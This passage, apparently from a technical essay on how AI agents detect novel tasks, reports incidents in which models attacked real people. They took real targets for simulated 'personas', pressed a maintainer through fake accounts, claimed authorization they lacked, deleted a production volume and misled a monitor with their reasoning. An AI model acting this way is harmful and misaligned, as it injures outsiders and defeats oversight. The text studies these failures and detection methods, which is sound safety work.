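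A model's wrong conclusion about its setting can also mislead those monitoring it. One of Anthropic's monitors checks transcripts afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50 percent. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not described the harm.

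### An exercise with real internet access

All four of these incidents began with a false statement in the prompt, but an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did not. According to AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, an agent acted against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. The tenth run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

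In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think no solution existed within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic judged the model's behavior severe and described both overreach and dishonesty.

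During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the organizers had invented them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would stop if it knew the situation was real. They took the summary it had been working from, replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and inserted up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainers were real people with no connection to the exercise, that the model was on the live internet, or that the attack would have real consequences. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

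With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25.

This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's experiment, where a single plain statement ended the original plan, but differences in set-up could explain it. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent output, before the model had committed to anything, and watched for five turns. Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of an attack already under way, which still listed further steps to take, and watched for up to 50 turns. A scope reminder quickly lost its effect, so a correction from many turns back may do little even if the model can repeat it on request. The Järviniemi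 experiment therefore shows that knowing the truth did not stop an attack in progress. It is weaker evidence about whether Mythos 5 would begin an attack against a person it knew to be real.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments for calling the maintainer simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was a planted AI agent. But human programmers often use such assistants. The file is about as likely to appear whether the maintainer is real or simulated, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the odds. The model also made the circular argument that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise.

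Every invalid argument favored a simulation. That alone is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because anyone defending a conclusion will mostly offer arguments for it. The stronger evidence is that, as the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though the tool results mostly pointed the other way. A language model that reviewed only those results found that they pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and supported a link in one.

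Other models had a smaller gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. AISI and Anthropic have arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organization, to review their transcripts.

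AISI also ran a broader test with 100 simulated hacking exercises. Four Claude models were in both that test and Anthropic's replication. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, while AISI's figures cover only attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's replication | Attempted delivery in AISI's exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
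| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate in both tests, but the two tests' rates for its successors differ by a factor of 30 or more. AISI's narrower definition probably explains part of this difference, and the rest presumably comes from how each test was built. Neither column can be used to forecast rates in real deployments.

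The numbers for newer models may also be low because those models suspected an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in one in only 2 percent of AISI's runs, and the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models improved or just recognized the test. A model that behaves well because it has recognized an alignment test could behave differently once it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it isn't in one.

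### A deletion in ordinary use

Anthropic considers this kind of behavior unlikely in everyday work, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything. But it also tested models outside hacking, on simulated software, data and operations jobs that they couldn't finish without crossing a boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

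The PocketOS agent misjudged how far its command would reach. In April 2026, it deleted a storage volume, guessing that this would affect only staging and not production, the live system that customers depend on. The agent was doing ordinary work, and no prompt had told it that its surroundings were fake.

The PocketOS case is closest to that of Opus 4.7, which knew that it was dealing with a real system and assumed the one fact that made its next step acceptable. But the evidence for PocketOS is much weaker. Anthropic could rerun Opus 4.7 with a banner added and see the attacks become less frequent, whereas the public evidence about the PocketOS agent's assumption is a confession written after the damage. Opus 4.7 also confessed in every sample when Anthropic asked who exactly had authorized it, but before that it had usually said that it was authorized. Rerunning the PocketOS agent from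 just before the deletion, with the provider's documentation supplied, would better test whether it acted because of its assumption about staging.

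## Detecting that a task is new

In the earlier example, nine signals in ten steps favored task B over task A by about 9,800 to 1, although the true task, C, was missing from the agent's list. Those odds measure only relative fit. Novelty detection, which means deciding that the current task matches none of the known ones, depends on absolute fit, which is how well a single task accounts for the data.

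B's absolute fit was poor. If B were the true task, nine or more signals would appear in ten steps only 4.6 percent of the time:

P(9 or more) = 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.046

After 18 signals in 20 steps, the odds for B over A are about 97 million to 1, but B would produce at least that many signals only 0.4 percent of the time.

A designer could have the agent raise an alarm whenever this probability drops below 5 percent, but repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If B is the task and the agent tests each new batch of ten steps, it has a 61 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 batches. Testing each batch separately also ignores evidence from earlier batches, which matters when every batch is only slightly odd.

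### Adding up evidence of a change

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a test from 1954 that carries evidence forward from one observation to the next. It keeps a running score S and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log [ P(xₜ | new task) / P(xₜ | known task) ])

The score can't fall below zero, so a long normal stretch doesn't build up a reserve that would hide a later change.

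With C as the new task and B as the known one, each signal adds ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, to the score, and each step without a signal subtracts ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. If C is the true task, the score rises by an average of 0.226 per observation. This is again the divergence from C to B, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With a threshold of 5, detection takes about 22 observations (5/0.226).

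If B is the true task, the score tends to fall and stay near zero, though a chance run of signals can still set off the alarm. The probability of climbing from zero to h before dropping back to zero is at most e⁻ʰ, so false alarms come at least eʰ observations apart on average. This minimum is 148 observations for a threshold of 5 and about 22,000 for a threshold of 10. Doubling the threshold therefore makes false alarms much rarer but only doubles the detection delay, to 44 observations. The delay is longer when the new task is more like the old one. At 0.02 nats per observation, the higher threshold would mean waiting for about 500 observations.

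This version's weakness is that the designer has to know what to look for. The calculation used C's signal rate, which the agent doesn't have. If the true rate were 0.75, the score would still drift downward, and a test tuned to C would be slow to detect anything. At a rate of 0.3, the score would fall even faster than under B.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) avoid having to specify the new task by replacing the logarithm with Aₜ − Ā, where Aₜ is a general anomaly score and Ā is its average on normal data. The running total can then respond to any change that affects the anomaly score. To set the threshold, they record the highest running total in each of a set of normal episodes and pick the level that only 1 percent of them exceed. Their published pseudocode omits the reset to zero from this step, and following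 it literally would set the threshold too low and allow more false alarms than intended.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

One way to get an anomaly score is to learn a model of the environment and measure how wrong its predictions are. Haider and colleagues did this in 2023 with PEDM, a set of neural networks that each predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a distribution, and PEDM draws several predictions ŝ from each. Its score is the squared distance from the actual next state s′ to the closest prediction:

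error = min |s′ − ŝ|²

A related score measures how much M networks disagree, where s̄ is their average prediction:

disagreement = (1/M) Σ |ŝₘ − s̄|²

Networks trained on different samples of the same data tend to agree where data was plentiful and diverge where it was scarce. Their disagreement is computed without the observed next state, s′, so it can warn of an unfamiliar action before the agent takes it. But it can also miss a change in what a familiar action does. If a robot's motor starts running backward while the robot stands in a familiar pose, the networks will all predict the usual movement, and disagreement will stay low even as the leg moves the wrong way. Prediction error would reveal the fault as soon as the leg moved.

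Prediction error misses faults that look normal at each step. Dust on a camera lens, for example, produces a run of similar errors instead of independent ones. Nasvytis and colleagues imitated this by adding sensor noise of constant size in which each error resembles the one before it. Their detector, DEXTER, computes features from a window of the last ten states, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then counts the random splits of the data needed to separate this window from the others, because unusual windows need fewer.

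The table compares the two detectors on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The delays are for each detector with CUSUM added, and the longest possible delay is 200 steps.

| Change | PEDM, AUROC | DEXTER, AUROC | PEDM, delay | DEXTER, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
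| Medium sensor noise becomes correlated | 0.60 | 0.89 | 133 steps | 13 steps |
| Small change in the strength of actions | 0.59 | 0.76 | 153 steps | 45 steps |
| Large change in the strength of actions | 0.94 | 0.64 | 2 steps | 50 steps |
| Strong outside force | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1 step | 200 steps |

Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors because each makes up for the other's weaknesses, but the combined system can raise up to twice as many false alarms as one detector alone. A more complicated detector isn't necessarily better. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data, and reports matching or beating other current detectors with about 600 times less computation.

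### False alarms, delay and blind spots

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of change, each starting a third of the way through an episode. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of six changes. The "false alarms" column gives the share of normal steps the detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95 percent of abnormal steps. The delay is for the threshold the detector actually used, and a delay of 334 steps means that it never raised an alarm.

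| Change | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Statistics over a window | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 steps |
| Stuck engine control | Density of familiar states | 0.919 | 51% | 45 steps |
| All movement exaggerated | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 steps |
| Movement gradually exaggerated | Prediction error | 0.869 | 49% | 326 steps |
| Delayed sensor readings | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% | 323 steps |
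| Movement exaggerated only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% | 334 steps |

Prediction error had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. Its threshold was its highest score on any held-out normal step, so it almost never raised a false alarm, but its true alarms usually came too late to be useful. A lower threshold would have shortened the delay but raised the figure in the "false alarms" column.

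A short delay doesn't prove good detection, because an alarm that goes off at random will sometimes go off shortly after a change. For the last change in the table, CUSUM raised its alarm soonest, after 146 steps on average, but its AUROC there was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. Its AUROC averaged 0.495 over all nine changes, so adding up a poor score over time didn't produce a good detector.

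Scores can also drift during a normal episode. One of the eight detectors, which measures how fast similar trajectories move apart, gave later steps higher scores than earlier ones 81 percent of the time when nothing had changed. Its AUROC was 0.901 when comparing steps before and after a change, but 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues compared abnormal steps with normal ones from the same point in the episode. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of the same problem, so results from a simple before-and-after comparison probably overstate what the detector can do.

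A detector that looks for unusual states would miss the delay in the sensor readings, because every late reading is a state that the lander really visited. A detector trained on known tasks can respond only to the features it learned there, and if it takes its input from the agent, it also misses whatever the agent ignores. The encoders that learned to recognize experts by their behavior made little use of rewards, so a novelty test on their output would overlook a strange reward. Anthropic's monitor had this problem with Mythos 5, since it flagged far fewer actions when it could read the model's mistaken reasoning. It seems safer to give a detector the raw observations without the agent's interpretation.

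### Adding a task to the list

An alarm only shows that the known tasks fit badly. With an open-ended task list, the agent can also add an entry for the new task. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced an early version of this approach, RL-CD. It keeps several models of the environment, uses whichever has predicted best recently, and starts a new one when even the best falls below a set threshold. As with BPR+, the detector of unknown opponents, a designer has to choose that threshold to suit the noise.

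Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018), in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, instead give the new task a probability of its own, using a rule called the Chinese restaurant process. (It imagines diners who tend to join the fuller tables but sometimes start an empty one.) At step t:

- P(known task i) = nᵢ / (t − 1 + α)
- P(new task) = α / (t − 1 + α)

Here nᵢ is the expected number of earlier observations that came from task i, and α controls how readily the agent adds tasks. The agent multiplies each task's prior by the probability of the latest observation under that task's model. If the product is larger for the new task than for every known task, the agent adds the new task to its list.

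The example with task B shows how much evidence this can take. To simplify, we assume that the agent applies the rule to whole episodes, with α = 1 and 100 earlier episodes of B. The starting odds are then 100 to 1 in favor of B over a new task. The agent knows nothing about the new task, so it considers every signal rate equally likely.

| Signals seen | Evidence for a new task over B | Resulting odds |
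|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 44 to 1 for B |
| 18 of 20 | 15 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 for B |
| 27 of 30 | 121 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 for a new task |
| 36 of 40 | 1,011 to 1 | 10 to 1 for a new task |

The agent rejects B after about 30 observations, even with no prior knowledge of C. A long history of B slows this down, and after 10,000 episodes of B the agent would need a little over 50 observations.

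Detecting a new task late can do lasting damage to the agent's model of an old one. At each step, Nagabandi and colleagues' method adjusts every model in proportion to the probability of its task, so while the agent still favors B, data from C will change its model of B. If that model comes to fit C well enough, the agent may never add a task for C, and it will have lost what it knew about B. If α is too large, however, noise leads the agent to split one task into several.

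In simulations of a cheetah and a six-legged crawler, Nagabandi and colleagues report that the method added tasks when conditions changed, recognized old ones when they returned, and outperformed earlier methods. However, it still predicts with only the model for the most likely task. The list of tasks can keep growing, but every new entry starts from the same pretrained network and represents its task in the same way, as a rule for predicting the next state.

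### Asking for help when several options remain

A robot with a person nearby can ask what the task is. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". It then reads the probability that the model gives to each choice.

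Those probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo corrects for them with a method called conformal prediction:

1. Collect N example situations and label the right option in each.
2. For each example, compute κ = 1 − (the probability the model gave the right option).
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε, and let q be the value of κ at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
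4. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. The guarantee is

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

provided that the new situation and the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Its κ is then equally likely to fall at any position among the N + 1 values. With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, q is the 341st smallest value, and the chance that the new κ is no larger is at least 341/401, just over 85 percent.

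This argument holds even if the language model is poor. A worse model leaves more options open, so the robot asks more often. On a set of kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues found that the robot asked in 67 percent of cases when it used Google's PaLM 2 and in 86 percent when it used the weaker GPT-3.5. With PaLM 2 it chose the right plan 87 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when it never asked. It completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not how well the arm carries it out. On a longer job, sorting toy food by a person's preferences, it asked for help at least once in 92 percent of trials.

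The main limitation for novelty detection is the assumption that the calibration examples and the present situation come from the same distribution, which a new task violates. A robot calibrated in a kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop, however careful the calibration was. The choice "an option not listed here" helps by giving the robot a way to express doubt about the listed options, but the language model still has to detect that something is missing.

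The guarantee also holds only on average. If a tenth of all situations involved metal in a microwave, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still meet its 85 percent target.

### When a language model should ask

The same choice arises for any language-model agent with an incomplete request. If p is the probability of the likeliest reading, L the loss from acting on a wrong one and c the cost of a question that would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

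(1 − p) × L > c

An agent that is 95 percent sure should go ahead if a mistake would be ten times as bad as asking a question, and ask if it would be a hundred times as bad.

Recent agents seem to guess too readily. Those in *Implicit Intelligence* often changed phone settings without checking where the music was playing, and those in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* often committed to early assumptions. But neither result measures how often agents ask questions, and even frequent questions would be weak evidence that an agent can tell when it is unsure, since Gopher asked "What's 6?" when there was no real doubt to resolve.

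Telling a model to report when it is unsure is a weak remedy. Ren and colleagues had the language model label itself certain or uncertain, which worked well at some success rates but gave the designer no way to set the error rate. Having the model list the plausible options itself worked worst among the methods that could ask for help.

Claude Opus 4.7 expressed the relevant doubt only when prompted. When Anthropic gave it three possible explanations for the company it was attacking, it assigned each a probability above 20 percent. A rule that kept every explanation above that level under consideration would have made it ask for clarification. But someone first had to think of the third explanation, an unconnected real company, and list it. Formal rules for when to ask work well for known ambiguities, but I expect them to work much less well when nobody has thought of the right explanation.

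### SAIL-ON: hidden changes to familiar games

A test of novelty detection is flawed if the people who build the detector also choose the novelties. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to avoid this in its SAIL-ON program. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page, the agency started the program because AI had mastered games with rigid rules, such as chess and Go, but adapted poorly to the changing conditions that troops face. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program ran from 2019 to 2023, with ten teams building agents and six building tests. The test builders kept their changes secret from the agent builders.

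The games included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, the shooting game ViZDoom and the pole-balancing task CartPole. By the end, agents had to cope with eight types of change, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. For example, rooks and bishops might swap starting places, or captured pieces might return after a delay.

Each trial began with ordinary games. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced one change and kept it for the rest of the trial. They then measured:

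- *false alarms*, the share of trials in which the agent reported a change before there was one
- *correct detections*, the share in which it reported a change only after there was one
- *delay*, the number of games from the change to the report, counting only correct detections
- *reaction*, the agent's performance after the change divided by a standard agent's performance before it

The delay should be read alongside the detection rate. An agent that notices only blatant changes will have a short delay, because the changes it misses don't count toward the delay.

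The most detailed results come from Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a library of about 45 to 50 changes to the game. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) reports that one agent detected 73.8 percent of the changes in an early evaluation, with no false alarms.

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen et al., 2023) describes an agent that predicts the state of the board from the known rules and treats any mismatch as a change. If a player with $500 pays the $50 jail fine, the agent predicts that $450 will remain. If $477 remains instead, it tries every possible fine, discards those that don't fit, and infers that the fine is now $23. Outside evaluators tested the agent on more than 60 changes in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. It raised no false alarms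 and missed only 20 percent of the hardest changes to relations between parts of the game.

The agent missed those because of how it played. One rule change affected only players who owned a complete color group, so an agent that never completed the group would never see its effect. The same problem arises when an opponent switches from Bully to Tit-for-Tat, and no detector can solve it by analyzing the same observations better. The absence of false alarms is also due in large part to the game, because money in Monopoly follows exact rules, whereas a robot's sensor readings never quite match its predictions.

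Detecting a change and playing well after it turned out to be fairly separate skills. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports these results for another Monopoly agent, which won 76 percent of its games when nothing had changed:

| Type of change | Changes detected | Games won afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes, medium difficulty | 90% | 94% |
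| New classes, hard | 48% | 29% |
| Representation, medium difficulty | 32% | 78% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% |

The agent missed about two thirds of the changes in representation but still won at least as often as before, presumably because those changes had little effect on the best way to play. Holder and colleagues likewise conclude that, across the program, performance after a change did not directly depend on detecting it accurately, because some agents were robust to the change.

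That is a fair argument against putting all effort into detection, but it assumes the score is what matters. An agent that attacks a real company can still find the flag and score full marks. When the harm doesn't show up in the agent's results, the agent still needs to notice that the setting has changed, however well it performs.

### After an alarm

Most alarms will be false if new tasks are rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 involves a new task, and a detector catches 90 percent of these and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal episodes. Then only about 8 percent of its alarms will be real. An agent that abandons its work at every alarm will waste a lot of effort, and its operators will be tempted to switch the detector off.

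A sensible first response is therefore small and reversible. The agent can pause any action it can't undo and look for an observation that would distinguish a new task from the known ones. The Monopoly agent might pay a small fine to check the price. A robot might move one joint slightly. An agent unsure whether it has permission should ask the system's owner.

If the doubt remains, the agent can hand over to a person, switch to a simpler controller that is safe in more conditions, or stop. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road. Stopping in a fast lane would be worse than driving on, so designers have to work out a safe way to stop for each system in advance.

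An agent may detect that a task is new well before it learns the task, or without ever learning it. After a change to the available actions, Thai and colleagues' agent won 83 percent of its board games when it updated its knowledge of the rules and 76 percent when it didn't. After changes to relations, the figures were 82 and 68 percent. Losing board games while learning does no harm, but an agent that learns by trial and error on a real system makes the mistakes that detection was supposed to prevent.

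An agent's willingness to stop depends on how stopping is scored. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a SAIL-ON scenario that gave an agent 1 point for detecting the change and completing its mission, 0.5 for detecting it and aborting, and 0 for failing. Under this scoring, the agent should carry on after detecting a change only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. This is much better than scoring an abort as a failure, which would reward carrying on at any odds. But a failure with casualties scores the same 0 as running out of time, so the threshold is too low wherever failure can hurt someone. If a failure with casualties scored −9, and every failure involved casualties, the agent would need a 95 percent chance of success to carry on.

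The agent also needs a working way to stop, which the early Opus 4.6 lacked, and it must not be able to override the alarm. Mythos 5 often took back its own admissions of possible harm. If an agent can reason its way past the alarm, it will probably dismiss the warning for the same reasons it misidentified the task. A separate program that suspends the agent's access until a person has looked would avoid this weakness, but it would make every false alarm more disruptive.
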